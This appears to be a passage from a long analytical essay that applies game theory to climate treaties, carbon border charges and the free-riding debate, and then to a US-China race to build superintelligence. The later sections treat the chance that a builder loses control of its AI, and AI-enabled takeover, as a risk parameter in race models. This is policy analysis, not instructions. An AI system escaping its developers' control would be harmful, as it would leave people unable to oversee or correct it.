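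The items that failed dealt more directly with the causes of warming. Countries could not agree on the programme to increase emissions cuts, guidance about what pledges should contain, or how the convention makes decisions. All three return to the agenda in Addis Ababa in November 2027. Saudi Arabia and Russia objected to the emissions programme, according to Down To Earth's *Fractured outcome at COP31 as rich nations block progress on key issues* (2026). Governments also pledged only about $50 million to the Adaptation Fund, which aims to raise at least $1.2 billion between 2026 and 2029.

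The pact that negotiators failed to agree on at Antalya would not have bound anyone, and existing pledges stand without it. Emissions kept rising after the 2023 Dubai text, which included the wording that Antalya lacked. Even if the negotiators had agreed, the shortfall in the pledges would be almost as large.

### A club with an entrance fee for outsiders

William Nordhaus, an American economist who later won a Nobel prize for his work on climate change, proposed a different design in *Climate Clubs* (2015). Members would agree on a minimum price for carbon dioxide, which each could impose through a tax or tradable permits. They would also charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members, so countries that stayed out would face a trade penalty, as under the Montreal Protocol.

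Nordhaus tested the idea in a model that divides the world into 15 regions and lets each join or leave according to its own economic interest. Without a tariff, he found no stable club that made more than minimal emissions cuts. With a target carbon price of $25 a tonne, a tariff of about 2 per cent was enough to bring in every region. At $50 a tonne, a tariff of around 5 per cent still achieved most of the possible gain. At $100 a tonne, most regions preferred to pay the tariff, even at 10 per cent.

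The club fails at high carbon prices because the cost of cutting emissions grows faster than the price. If companies make the cheapest cuts first, and the cost of each further tonne rises in proportion to the amount already cut, doubling the price doubles the cuts and quadruples their total cost. Suppose that a $25 price costs a country 0.1 per cent of its income, and that its exports to members are worth 10 per cent of its income. If its exporters bear the whole tariff, a tariff of 1 per cent is enough to make joining worthwhile. A $50 price costs 0.4 per cent of income, so the tariff must be 4 per cent. A $100 price costs 1.6 per cent, so the tariff must be 16 per cent.

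This limitation is serious because the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 2023 that each tonne of carbon dioxide does about $190 of damage. A club could probably not sustain a carbon price that high with moderate tariffs, so it would move the world only part of the way to the price the damage justifies. The example also assumes that the club already has many members and buys exports worth 10 per cent of the country's income. A club of two or three small countries could offer outsiders very little, so a country or bloc with a large market has to start it.

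Nordhaus also assumed that countries would change international trade law so that outsiders could not lawfully retaliate. If outsiders retaliated anyway, the tariff would hurt members too, and the threat to impose it would be less credible. The G7 group of rich democracies set up a body called the Climate Club in 2022, but it does not penalize outsiders, so by Nordhaus's reasoning it should have little effect on which countries cut emissions.

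### Europe's carbon border charge

The EU has come closer than anyone to trying the idea. European factories need a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. To stop production moving to places where emissions are free, the EU created the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism, a charge on imported iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity. Importers have had to report the emissions from these goods since October 2023. The charge applies to imports since January 2026, and from February 2027 importers can buy certificates to pay it.

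The charge starts low because European factories still receive many of their permits free. Suppose a European steelmaker gets free permits for 1.5 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel, an imported tonne caused 2 tonnes of emissions, and a permit costs €80. In 2026 the importer can deduct 97.5 per cent of the free amount, so it owes permits for 2 − 0.975 × 1.5 ≈ 0.54 tonnes, or about €43. The EU will reduce the free permits to zero by 2034, and the charge on the same steel would then be €160.

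Importers can also deduct any carbon price already paid where the goods were made. This gives a foreign government a reason to introduce one. If its steelmakers are going to pay €160 either way, it would rather collect the money itself than let it go to the EU.

Turkey, which sells much of its steel to Europe, passed a climate law in July 2025 that provides for emissions trading. China extended its carbon market to steel, cement and aluminium the same year, and India has been setting up a market that covers some of the same industries. The timing suggests that the European charge had some influence, especially in Turkey. It is weaker evidence for China, whose government had long planned to add heavy industry. Nobody has yet paid for a certificate, so any effect so far comes from what governments and companies expect.

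The charge is much narrower than Nordhaus's tariff. It applies to only a few goods, so a country that exports none of them to Europe can ignore it. It also depends on the emissions from producing each shipment, so a country with both clean and dirty steelworks can send Europe the clean steel and sell the dirty steel elsewhere without reducing its emissions. Most emissions come from things that never cross a border, such as power stations, cars and heating. Nordhaus preferred a uniform tariff partly for this reason.

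Russia brought a complaint against the charge at the World Trade Organization in May 2025, and that August the United States got the EU to promise to look for more flexibility in applying it. In Belém, developing countries won three annual dialogues on climate-related trade measures. According to OGN News, this was the first time a conference's main decision had mentioned such measures. Developing countries complained about the charge again in Antalya. If the Turkish account is correct, trade was one of the subjects on which the EU refused to compromise.

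Their objection is partly about who pays. Under the Montreal Protocol, countries that faced a trade ban could get money from the Multilateral Fund to replace their CFCs. The revenue from the border charge goes to European budgets, and some of the exporting countries that face it are much poorer and did far less to cause the warming. Using part of the money to help those countries build cleaner factories would make the charge more like the Montreal Protocol, and might make it harder for their governments to call it protectionism.

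## Whether free-riding explains slow climate policy

Climate clubs and border charges make sense if governments cut emissions too little because they free-ride on other countries' cuts. *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (Aklin and Mildenberger, 2020) argues that this diagnosis is mostly wrong. It reviews quantitative data, archives and interviews with policymakers, and finds that the evidence for free-riding is weak given how influential the theory is.

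Aklin and Mildenberger take the free-riding theory to predict that governments will act on climate when others act, hold back when others hold back, and do little unless a treaty restrains free-riders. They report that governments adopt climate policies regardless of what other governments do and whether such a treaty exists.

Several episodes fit the view that free-riding is not the main cause of slow climate policy. Finland introduced a carbon tax in 1990, and Sweden and Norway followed in 1991, before the UN climate convention existed. When the United States, then the world's largest emitter, rejected the Kyoto Protocol in 2001, other rich countries had an excuse to drop it too, but most ratified it, and the European Union opened its carbon market in 2005. After President Trump announced in 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement, no other member followed.

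The American rejection of Kyoto is harder to interpret. The Senate objected that developing countries were exempt, which is a complaint about free-riding. But a coal company that wanted no climate policy would also have had good reason to complain about China's exemption, so the objection doesn't show what drove the opposition.

Aklin and Mildenberger propose a different explanation, distributive conflict, in which those who gain from climate policy struggle against those who lose within each country. Coal miners, oil companies and steelmakers can foresee their losses and have organisations to fight against them. The people who would gain are more scattered, and some work in industries that barely exist yet. On this account, a government acts when the winners are stronger than the losers at home, whatever other countries are doing.

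Free-riding and internal opposition can often explain the same behaviour. In 2010 the EU promised to cut emissions by 20 per cent by 2020, and by 30 per cent if other countries also acted. It never moved to 30 per cent. The EU may have been refusing to let others free-ride, but Poland and much of European heavy industry opposed the higher target anyway.

### A free-rider that always cuts one unit

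Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023) replied in *Comment* that standard models of collective action imply neither of the two predictions. If they are right, the fact that governments act without a treaty and don't match one another is not evidence for or against free-riding.

The ten-country example from the discussion of Paris pledges shows how this can happen. If the other nine countries cut *O* units between them, a country that cuts *a* units gets *O* + *a* in benefits and pays *a*²/2 for its own cut, which leaves it with these payoffs:

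| The country cuts | Others cut nothing | Others cut 1 unit each | Others cut 10 units each |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0 units** | 0 | 9 | 90 |
| **1 unit** | 0.5 | 9.5 | 90.5 |
| **2 units** | 0 | 9 | 90 |
| **10 units** | −40 | −31 | 50 |

In every column, the country does best by cutting one unit. It acts without a treaty and cuts the same amount whatever the others do. This is the pattern Aklin and Mildenberger describe, yet free-riding is the only problem in the example, and it leaves each country with 9.5 instead of 50.

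Other models assume that each further cut in emissions brings a smaller benefit, and so predict that a free-riding country will do less when others do more. *Learning and Free-Riding in International Climate Policymaking*, a 2025 paper by the political scientist Justin Melnick, lists Kennard and Schnakenberg's own model among those that make this assumption.

Their reply seems logically right, but if free-riding is compatible with governments ignoring one another, the history of climate policy also gives the theory little positive support. Aklin and Mildenberger (2023) maintained their position in a response titled *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics*.

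A better test is whether a government would do more if others bound themselves to do the same. All ten countries in the example would sign a treaty requiring cuts of ten units. A government that depends on its coal industry might not. Suppose it gives the cost of cutting emissions three times its real weight, because the people who bear that cost are so influential. It then acts as though cutting *a* units costs 3*a*²/2. The table shows how much it would choose to cut, alone or under a treaty that binds all ten countries to the same cut:

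| | Acting alone | Under a binding treaty |
|---|---|---|
| **Costs given their real weight** | 1 unit | 10 units |
| **Costs given three times their weight** | 0.33 units | 3.3 units |

The columns differ because of free-riding, and the rows differ because of distributive conflict. Both may affect a country that cuts only 0.33 units.

The table also suggests that free-riding can explain why a country stops at one unit, but not why it stops short of that, because it would gain from the first unit even if it cared nothing for foreigners. Many governments subsidise petrol, diesel or coal, which costs their taxpayers money and makes their own air dirtier. Free-riding does not explain these subsidies, which may instead be meant to protect drivers or miners.

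### Do voters care what other countries do?

If voters mainly fear that other countries will exploit them, climate action abroad should make them more willing to pay. Bechtel, Scheve and van Lieshout (2022), in *Improving public support for climate action through multilateralism*, tested this in France, Germany and Britain in April 2019, with 2,000 people in each country. Support was 53 per cent among people who read that their country would introduce a carbon tax, and 59 per cent among those who read that their country and other major economies would.

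Foreign participation may raise support for the tax largely because people believe joint action works better. When people also read that most experts expected the tax to prevent only a few of the damaging effects of climate change, foreign participation made almost no difference. But when they read that it would prevent most of them, foreign participation still raised support from 57 to 62 per cent. If this belief were the whole explanation, foreign participation should have made no difference in either case.

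A second experiment, which also included about 4,000 Americans, asked people to choose between pairs of policies with different costs at home and abroad. In France, for example, the low cost was €28 a month per household and the high cost was €113, and there was one level above that. Raising domestic costs from low to high reduced support by 17 percentage points. Raising them to the highest level reduced it by 25 points when other countries paid very little and by 21 points when they paid a lot.

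People responded to what others paid, but far more weakly than to what they paid themselves. They also preferred policies under which both sides paid the same, and disliked higher costs abroad, whereas free-riders should want foreigners to pay more.

Promises seem to matter less than action. *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change* (Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger, 2023) reports a survey of more than 10,000 people in ten countries, conducted in October 2021, just before the Glasgow conference. More than 120 countries had made pledges that depended partly on money or emissions cuts from other countries. Indonesia, for example, promised to cut emissions by 29 per cent on its own and by up to 40 per cent with international support.

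Participants first read that countries would need to cut emissions by an average of 30 per cent by 2030, and said how much their own country should promise. Later they learned of a hypothetical foreign pledge and answered again. The researchers set the foreign pledge relative to each person's first answer. For someone who had said 40 per cent, it could be:

- 30 per cent, whatever other countries did
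- 30 per cent, plus 10 more if others agreed to the same
- 40 per cent, whatever other countries did
- 40 per cent, plus 10 more if others agreed to the same
- 50 per cent, whatever other countries did

Only the last raised the cut people wanted at home, and only slightly. An offer to go from 40 to 50 per cent if others did the same had no such effect. People wanted smaller cuts at home after a foreign pledge of 30 per cent than after one of 40 per cent, which suggests some matching, but they may simply have adjusted their answers towards the number they had just seen. The combined results exclude Germans, who did not see all the versions because of a coding error.

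In another part of the study, people chose between pledges for their own country. They generally preferred unconditional pledges up to about 30 per cent, the level they had read was necessary. For the largest pledges, making the last 10 points depend on other countries raised support by about 5 percentage points. The EU made a similar offer in 2010, promising one cut unconditionally and a further cut that depended on other countries.

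Conditional pledges did not increase support for foreign funding either. When people were asked which of two developing countries should get help with cutting emissions, they were less willing to support one that made part of its pledge conditional, unless it had also promised a lot unconditionally. Aklin and colleagues suggest that a conditional pledge may make a country look less serious about the problem.

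When some countries break their climate commitments, public support for climate agreements in other countries may not fall much. In *Commitment-Failures Are Unlikely to Undermine Public Support for the Paris Agreement*, Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer surveyed about 3,000 people in China and 3,000 in the United States. Both groups cared how much other countries contributed to a climate agreement, but learning that others had failed to keep their commitments was unlikely to turn them against the agreement.

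These surveys count against the idea that voters face a prisoner's dilemma, but no respondent had to pay a carbon tax. The ten-country study described cuts only as possibly "expensive", which may have made it easy to give a generous answer. Governments also listen to companies, and a steelmaker may worry about foreign competitors more than an ordinary voter does.

### Do governments follow one another?

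Melnick studied the climate laws of 199 countries and the EU from 1990 to 2024. Countries were more likely to pass climate laws after a year in which others had passed many, even after adjusting for each country's own trend. The strictness of environmental policy showed the same pattern. This is the opposite of what we would expect if countries mainly took advantage of one another's efforts, because each would then pass fewer laws after others had passed more.

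American elections provide a somewhat better test, because they suddenly change what other governments expect from a large emitter. After Joe Biden's victory in 2020, the chance that a country would adopt a climate law in a given month, which averaged about 12 per cent over the period, rose by 7 percentage points. After Donald Trump's victory in 2016 it fell by 2 points, which could easily be random variation. Other governments showed no sign of doing more to make up for Trump, or less because they could rely on Biden.

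The election result has two limitations. Melnick estimated the effect of Biden's victory using data from about four years on each side of it, a period that includes the pandemic and the run-up to the Glasgow climate summit. Melnick adjusted for seasonal patterns and trends within countries, but a simultaneous worldwide push for climate laws could still look like a response to the election. The laws also include some on adaptation, such as flood protection, which mostly benefits the country that pays for it. Free-riding theory therefore doesn't predict that governments will leave adaptation to others.

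A positive correlation also doesn't show that countries are doing enough. As Melnick also points out, doing less *because* others do more is different from doing too little. In the ten-country example, a government that cuts two units instead of one after watching its neighbours is still eight units short of the best joint outcome.

Melnick argues that governments learn from one another whether a green economy will benefit them. Suppose a country's payoff is θ√A − *a*, where *a* is its own effort, A is the total effort of two countries, and θ is how much it expects to gain from the transition. It maximizes its payoff by bringing A up to θ²/4. If θ is 4 and the other country does nothing, it contributes 4. If the other country has already contributed 1, it contributes only 3, so it free-rides. But the other country's investment may also make the first country more optimistic. If θ rises to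 4.5, the best total is about 5.06 and the first country contributes 4.06, so the learning effect slightly outweighs the incentive to free-ride.

Governments' pledges for the Glasgow climate summit are also consistent with some matching of each other's ambition. Governments strengthened their pledges more when countries they worked with in many international organisations had already set strong targets. There was no sign that they weakened their pledges when their trading partners had already set strong targets.

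Whether foreign pressure changes a country's climate policy still depends on domestic politics. *The politics of pledges*, a London School of Economics thesis that draws on 76 interviews, examines how such pressure affected Australia and Canada in 2021. Canada raised its 2030 target that year from a 30 per cent cut in emissions to at least 40 per cent. Australia kept its target of 26 to 28 per cent until voters replaced the government in May 2022. The new government raised it to 43 per cent within weeks.

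Five countries submitted stronger pledges in 2022: Australia, Norway, Singapore, Thailand and the United Arab Emirates. Aldal, in *Exploring the problem structure of policy making*, compared their speeches at climate conferences with their press releases at home. All five drew on both explanations, collective action and domestic conflict. They talked about collective action more abroad than at home, and more in 2022 than in 2021. The two democracies, Australia and Norway, mentioned domestic conflict more than the other three did.

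Speeches should be treated with caution as evidence of what drives climate policy. Ministers have good reason to talk about shared effort at a climate conference, but at home they may have to answer to people in a mining town. Evidence from five countries that raised their pledges also can't show what stopped the others from doing so.

### When clean energy is the cheaper choice

Between 2010 and 2023 the cost of electricity from new large solar plants fell by about 90 per cent, and the price of lithium-ion battery packs fell by a similar proportion. Cheaper batteries have made electric cars a realistic choice for many more drivers. A country that replaces imported oil and gas now saves money and gets cleaner air for itself, as well as its share of the benefits of a stable climate.

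If each unit of emissions a country cuts also saves that country *s*, a selfish country in the ten-country example cuts 1 + *s* units, while the best outcome for all ten together requires each to cut 10 + *s*.

| Private saving per unit | Selfish cut | Best joint cut | Selfish cut as a share of the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 1 | 10 | 10% |
| **2** | 3 | 12 | 25% |
| **5** | 6 | 15 | 40% |
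| **10** | 11 | 20 | 55% |

As clean energy gets cheaper, a selfish country can end up cutting more than the old ideal of ten units. But the ideal rises too, and the country still falls nine units short of it in every row, because it ignores the benefit of its cuts to the other nine countries. The cuts that free-riding still prevents are likely to be in industries such as cement and aviation, where clean methods remain expensive.

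The political scientist Thomas Hale (2018), in *Catalytic cooperation*, disputes the usual picture of climate policy as a hard collective action problem, partly because early action can make later action easier. German subsidies for solar power and Chinese mass production helped to lower prices for everyone, including countries that had done nothing. Those countries had free-ridden on the technology's development, but they could then install it for their own benefit.

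Lower prices don't remove the domestic conflict over climate policy. Coal miners earn no wages from a cheap solar farm, and governments lose fuel tax when drivers switch to electric cars. But solar installers and battery makers become a lobby of their own as they grow. If free-riding were the only obstacle, countries should at least adopt whatever already saves them money. The distributive conflict explanation instead predicts uneven progress even where clean power is cheap, with faster change in countries where the new industries are strong.

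### Stronger treaties or stronger coalitions

If free-riding is the main obstacle, governments should focus on treaties with penalties, such as Nordhaus's climate club, and a binding promise from China should make a large American emissions cut easier to pass. If distributive conflict is the main obstacle, that promise would remove one of the opponents' arguments but leave most of their reasons for opposing the cut. Governments would then do better to pay for new jobs in coal regions, return carbon tax revenue to households and help clean industries grow until they can defend the policy themselves.

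Sabel and Victor argue in the *Boston Review* that trying to solve the free-rider problem paralysed global climate policy, and that insisting on settling the politics first could stall action at home in the same way. They would rather start solving practical problems before the political questions are resolved.

The evidence so far suggests that governments neglect cuts that would benefit their own countries because of domestic conflict, and most of them should probably begin by addressing it. In the surveys, people's own costs affected their support several times as much as the costs to other countries did. But compensating people at home only gets a government to make the cuts that are in its own country's interest, which is one unit out of ten in the original example. The more expensive cuts would still need some agreement that other countries will make them too.

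Some policies address both free-riding and domestic opposition. Europe's carbon border charge puts pressure on foreign governments and gives European steelmakers some protection from competitors who pay nothing for their emissions. That protection makes the steelmakers less likely to oppose a high carbon price at home. A parliament in which they have influence might never approve a treaty designed only to punish free-riders.

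## The race to build superintelligence: which game the states are in

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in a widely read 2024 essay that the United States and China would probably race to build superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds humans across most intellectual work. He called the hope of a safety treaty "fanciful", citing what he saw as the poor record of climate treaties. He reasoned that a country that fell a few months behind might stay behind for good, so each country would have a strong reason to break any agreement and would expect the other to break it too.

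The commentator Hunter Ash made a similar argument in 2026. A country can build nuclear weapons and never use them, which is why deterrence works. But if superintelligence is as powerful as people fear, building it and using it are the same act, and a country that has held back from building it has nothing to retaliate with.

Both men describe a prisoner's dilemma. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, quotes them and argues that their conclusion holds only if the risk of catastrophe is low enough.

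### An early model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents one of the first formal models of the race. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

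A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 in a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. If nobody knows how capable any team is, cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth *se* more than losing. The cut also adds ε/*n* to the chance that the team wins and causes a disaster. The two effects balance when

*s* = μ/(*en*),

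or at full safety if this exceeds 1. More teams and more enmity therefore both make the winner less careful. The table uses the model's formulas to give the chance of disaster when μ is 1, so that dropping all precautions can make up for the largest possible gap in capability.

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams, enmity 1** | 50% | 67% | 67% |
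| **Two teams, enmity 0.5** | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| **Five teams, enmity 1** | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Surprisingly, information makes the race more dangerous. When everyone's capability is public, the leader needs to go only fast enough to stay ahead of the second team, so its safety level is its lead divided by *e*. Against a bitter rival (*e* = 1), a team with a lead of 0.8 keeps 80 per cent of full safety, while one with a lead of 0.1 keeps only 10 per cent.

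The model assumes that every team builds, so it can show how careless a race can become but not whether anyone should enter it. It also assumes that a disaster is never worse than losing to the most hated rival. Whether states face a prisoner's dilemma depends on whether they should enter the race and on how bad a disaster would be compared with losing.

### When building alone pays

In the LessWrong post's model, each country chooses either to build superintelligence or to hold back. *p* is the chance that a builder loses control of its AI, W is the value of winning the race safely, and D is the harm that a loss of control does to everyone. Losing to a rival that keeps control has a payoff of −W. If both build, each has an even chance of finishing first, so the expected gain and loss from the race cancel out, leaving only the risk of catastrophe.

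| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −(1 − *p*)W − *p*D, (1 − *p*)W − *p*D |
| **A builds** | (1 − *p*)W − *p*D, −(1 − *p*)W − *p*D | −*p*D, −*p*D |

If B builds, A does better by building too, because it then has a chance of avoiding defeat and the risk of catastrophe is no higher. If B holds back, A should also hold back when building alone is worth less than nothing:

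(1 − *p*)W − *p*D < 0, or *p* > W/(W + D).

If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the cut-off is 10 per cent. If it is 99 times as bad, the cut-off is 1 per cent. Below the cut-off the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and above it a stag hunt. With W = 1 and D = 9, A's payoffs on each side of the cut-off are:

| | *p* = 5% | *p* = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| **Both hold back** | 0 | 0 |
| **A builds alone** | 0.50 | −1.00 |
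| **Both build** | −0.45 | −1.80 |
| **B builds alone** | −1.40 | −2.60 |

Ash wrote that restraint makes sense only if the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". The cut-off is that high only if D is no larger than W, that is, if losing control of a superintelligence is no worse for a country than losing the race to its rival. Few people who take the danger seriously would accept that assumption.

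The harm of losing the race doesn't affect the cut-off, because a country deciding whether to build while its rival holds back has no race to lose. Fear of losing matters only when a country doubts that its rival will hold back.

### What the leaders believe

No one has measured *p* or D, so which game the states are in depends on what decision-makers believe about them. According to the LessWrong post, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and Elon Musk have both put the chance of AI catastrophe at 10 per cent or more. Sam Altman of OpenAI has said it is "not zero". Given those beliefs, it is hard to argue that the race is a prisoner's dilemma unless D is fairly small.

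But presidents sign treaties, and President Trump has dismissed warnings of an AI takeover as a hoax, according to *Mỹ*, a report in the Vietnamese newspaper An ninh Thủ đô. If he believes that, his *p* is close to zero.

At very low risk, the game may be deadlock, in which both countries prefer the race to mutual restraint. Suppose losing costs half as much as winning gains, perhaps because the winner's medicines and technology spread to everyone. With W = 1 and D = 9, two countries that both race then expect a gain as long as *p* is below about 2.7 per cent, so they are in deadlock. Between 2.7 and 10 per cent they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and above 10 per cent in a stag hunt. Two governments facing the same technology and the same rival could therefore be in any of the three games, depending only on how dangerous they think the technology is.

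The states also have to agree about the danger, because one unconcerned government is enough to start a race. If China thinks *p* is 20 per cent and the United States thinks it is 2 per cent, China would hold back if the United States did. But the United States would build anyway, and China would expect this and build too.

Political short-termism has a similar effect. If the benefits of winning come within a president's term and the catastrophe would probably come later, the president may discount D. Counting only a third of D would raise the cut-off from 10 to 25 per cent.

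### A leader and a laggard

The two countries in the LessWrong post are equally likely to win. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives one country a lead. Each country either races, with a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses to make its AI completely safe before continuing. A safe win is worth 1, and C is the harm from a catastrophe on the same scale. The loser of a safe race gets 1 − A, where A is the winner's advantage.

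Pausing lowers a country's chance of winning. How much it does so depends on σ, the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence, through B = 0.15/σ. If *r* is the rival's chance of winning when both do the same thing, a country should pause in reply to a pause when

C ≥ (A/0.15)(1 − e⁻ᴮ)*r* − 1,

and should pause even against a racing rival when

C ≥ (0.85A/0.15)(eᴮ − 1)*r* − 1.

The table gives these thresholds for a winner-takes-all race (A = 1) with σ at 0.1.

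| | Pauses if the rival pauses | Pauses even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Either of two equal countries** | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 |
| **Leader with an 88% chance of winning** | always | C above 1.4 |
| **Laggard with a 12% chance of winning** | C above 3.6 | C above 16.4 |

Roussel and colleagues describe four possible outcomes, which they call strategic worlds. Equal countries are in "Preemption" when C is below 1.6, where a race is the only stable outcome. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they are in "Trust", a stag hunt. Above 8.9 they are in "Safe Harmony", where each would pause whatever the other did. The fourth world, "Subversion", occurs only when the countries are unequal. If C is between 1.4 and 3.6, the leader in the table pauses because it has little to gain from haste, and the laggard races because the pause gives it a chance to overtake.

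The thresholds look lower than those in the LessWrong post partly because payoffs are measured from a different zero point. Here the loser gets 0, and two equal countries that pause each expect 0.5.

Once C passes 3.6, both unequal countries pause. The leader would pause whatever the laggard did, and the laggard then prefers to follow. Two equal countries with the same C would still have to trust each other to pause. Inequality can therefore make restraint easier, if the laggard is frightened enough too.

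American officials say that the United States is well ahead. If they are right, the United States has less reason to hurry than China does in this model, so their determination to go faster suggests that they think C is very low or don't think haste adds much risk.

Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm from losing control has been rising. They cite researchers' warnings, opinion polls, President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety and the AI safety institutes that several governments set up. But public concern changes the game only if it influences the people who decide whether to race, and Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

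### What first place is worth

A smaller advantage for the winner also makes restraint easier. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, reducing that advantage from 1 to 0.7 lowers the two thresholds for equal countries from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 5.9.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, reach a similar result for AGI. They work at RAND, the birthplace of the prisoner's dilemma. In their model one of two countries will certainly build AGI, and each chooses a normal or an accelerated pace. First place is worth A, second place is worth B, and acceleration by either country costs both of them *c*. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates finishes first with probability *x*. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma when

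(0.5 − *x*)(A − B) > *c*.

Suppose first place is worth 10, second place 4, *x* is 0.2 and *c* is 1. Accelerating alone then brings an expected gain of 0.3 × 6 = 1.8, which is more than *c*, so both states accelerate. If second place were worth 8, the gain would be 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, which is less than *c*, and neither would want to accelerate first. Sharing the benefits of AI could therefore remove the incentive to accelerate first, even if the states feared AI no more than before.

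In a second version, AGI may take many years to arrive and each year's progress earns money. A country may accelerate if doing so brings higher annual profits, even when the race for AGI itself isn't worth the risk, especially while AGI still seems far away. Abraham and colleagues find that restraint becomes easier to sustain over a long wait only if the normal pace is more rewarding than accelerating.

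Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that first place is worth as much as its supporters think. Racing makes most sense if AGI brings a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate every other country. But a country whose AI is only slightly behind may still be able to defend itself, particularly if it has nuclear weapons. The winner might need a very large lead, and several things make one hard to keep:

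- Followers can learn from the leader's published models, or train their own on its models' answers.
- On a five-level scale of security against theft, AI companies are usually placed at level two or three, too low to stop a determined foreign government from stealing a model.
- A rival that sees itself falling behind may sabotage or attack the leader's data centres.

If winning has only a 50 per cent chance of bringing the expected advantage, its value falls from W to 0.5W. If D is nine times the original W, the cut-off drops from 10 per cent to about 5 per cent.

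Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate their argument with a prisoner's dilemma in which racing alone is worth 4 and mutual restraint 3. Because of their doubts about the prize, they lower the 4 to 3, so a state no longer gains by racing when the other holds back. They say that only the order of these numbers matters, but the two are now tied, and a government that thought racing alone was worth even slightly more than mutual restraint would be back in the original dilemma.

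### The case for racing

The strategic case for racing rests on the fear that an authoritarian government would use superintelligence to dominate other countries and entrench its own rule. Amodei and Altman have said that a more democratic world depends on democracies building AGI first. People who hold this view may accept that a race is dangerous but think losing it would be worse.

They also have a good argument about safety. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader that knows it is far ahead can be careful and still win, so an American lead might make caution possible at the end of the race. Researchers also learn to control advanced AI partly by studying it, and better AI can help them, so slowing everything down might delay the systems they need. And if AI could cure diseases and make poor countries rich, a delay would mean more deaths.

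But a lead helps only if the leader eventually uses it to be more cautious and its rival doesn't speed up in response. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a race leaves less time for safety work at every stage. If AI improves twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation before the next replaces it. Tests for dangerous behaviour are also of little use to a country that can't risk stopping when it finds some.

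Even a superintelligence that obeys its operators would be dangerous, because someone could seize control of it and misuse it. AI that could locate nuclear submarines might make a first strike look feasible, and a country about to lose the race might start a war to prevent its rival from winning. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that, if this is true, a race risks war as well as loss of control, so states that want to survive should prefer to cooperate.

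The LessWrong post assumes that a race is no more dangerous than one country building alone. Suppose instead that a lone builder has a 5 per cent chance of losing control and two racing countries have a 20 per cent chance. With W = 1 and D = 9, a country whose rival is building has an expected payoff of −1.40 if it stays out and −1.80 if it joins the race. It now does better to stay out, though it would still do better to build if its rival held back. Game theorists call this chicken, after the contest in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Each government would have a reason to announce early that nothing will make it stop, and if both do so and neither backs down, they end up in the race with the 20 per cent risk.

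Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on whether a country should race if its rival is certain to race. They argue that no rival is certain to, and that declaring a race may start one. In 2025 they thought the United States and China weren't yet racing, because governments were investing relatively little, researchers still moved between countries, and many developers published their models. By late 2026 American officials were speaking openly of a race they meant to win.

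### How a stag hunt ends in a race

Even above the cut-off, both countries may build, because building remains the best reply to a rival that builds. With the payoffs in the LessWrong post, A should hold back only if its confidence that B will hold back exceeds

(1 − *p*)W / (*p*D).

If D is nine times W, A needs to be 44 per cent sure that the other state will hold back when *p* is 20 per cent, and 81 per cent sure when *p* is 12 per cent. So a stag hunt is hardly easier to solve than a prisoner's dilemma when the risk of catastrophe is just above the cut-off, but a high risk leaves much more room for doubt.

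Here the fear of losing does matter. The 44 per cent would rise to 62 per cent if losing were three times as bad as winning is good, and fall to 33 per cent if losing were only a quarter as bad. This is one reason to consider plans that make losing less harmful. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States concentrate on resilience and on defences against AI-enabled attacks, whatever course the technology takes. The plan isn't offered as a way to restrict AI, but a country that could survive losing would risk less by holding back.

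The blog post *Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025) is more pessimistic. It argues that overfishing and climate change do visible damage over many years, which gives countries time to see that cooperation benefits them, whereas a race to AGI may be over after one round, and rivals cannot see each other's progress or safety failures. The post still leaves room for cooperation. Defecting benefits the winner only if it can control what it builds, so clear evidence that it can't would turn the game into a stag hunt. Such evidence would have to convince both governments, and each would have to know that the other was convinced.

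### Checking chips and data centres

An inspector has to find a secret project before it is finished, because there may be no later round in which to retaliate. Suppose *p* is 5 per cent and D is nine times W, which is a prisoner's dilemma. Building alone is worth 0.50. If the other country discovers the project in time and starts building too, both get −0.45. With a chance *v* of discovery, a secret project is worth

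0.50(1 − *v*) − 0.45*v* = 0.50 − 0.95*v*,

which is negative once *v* exceeds about 53 per cent. Good enough verification could therefore support an agreement even in a prisoner's dilemma. The example assumes that the second country can catch up completely, so discovery has to come early.

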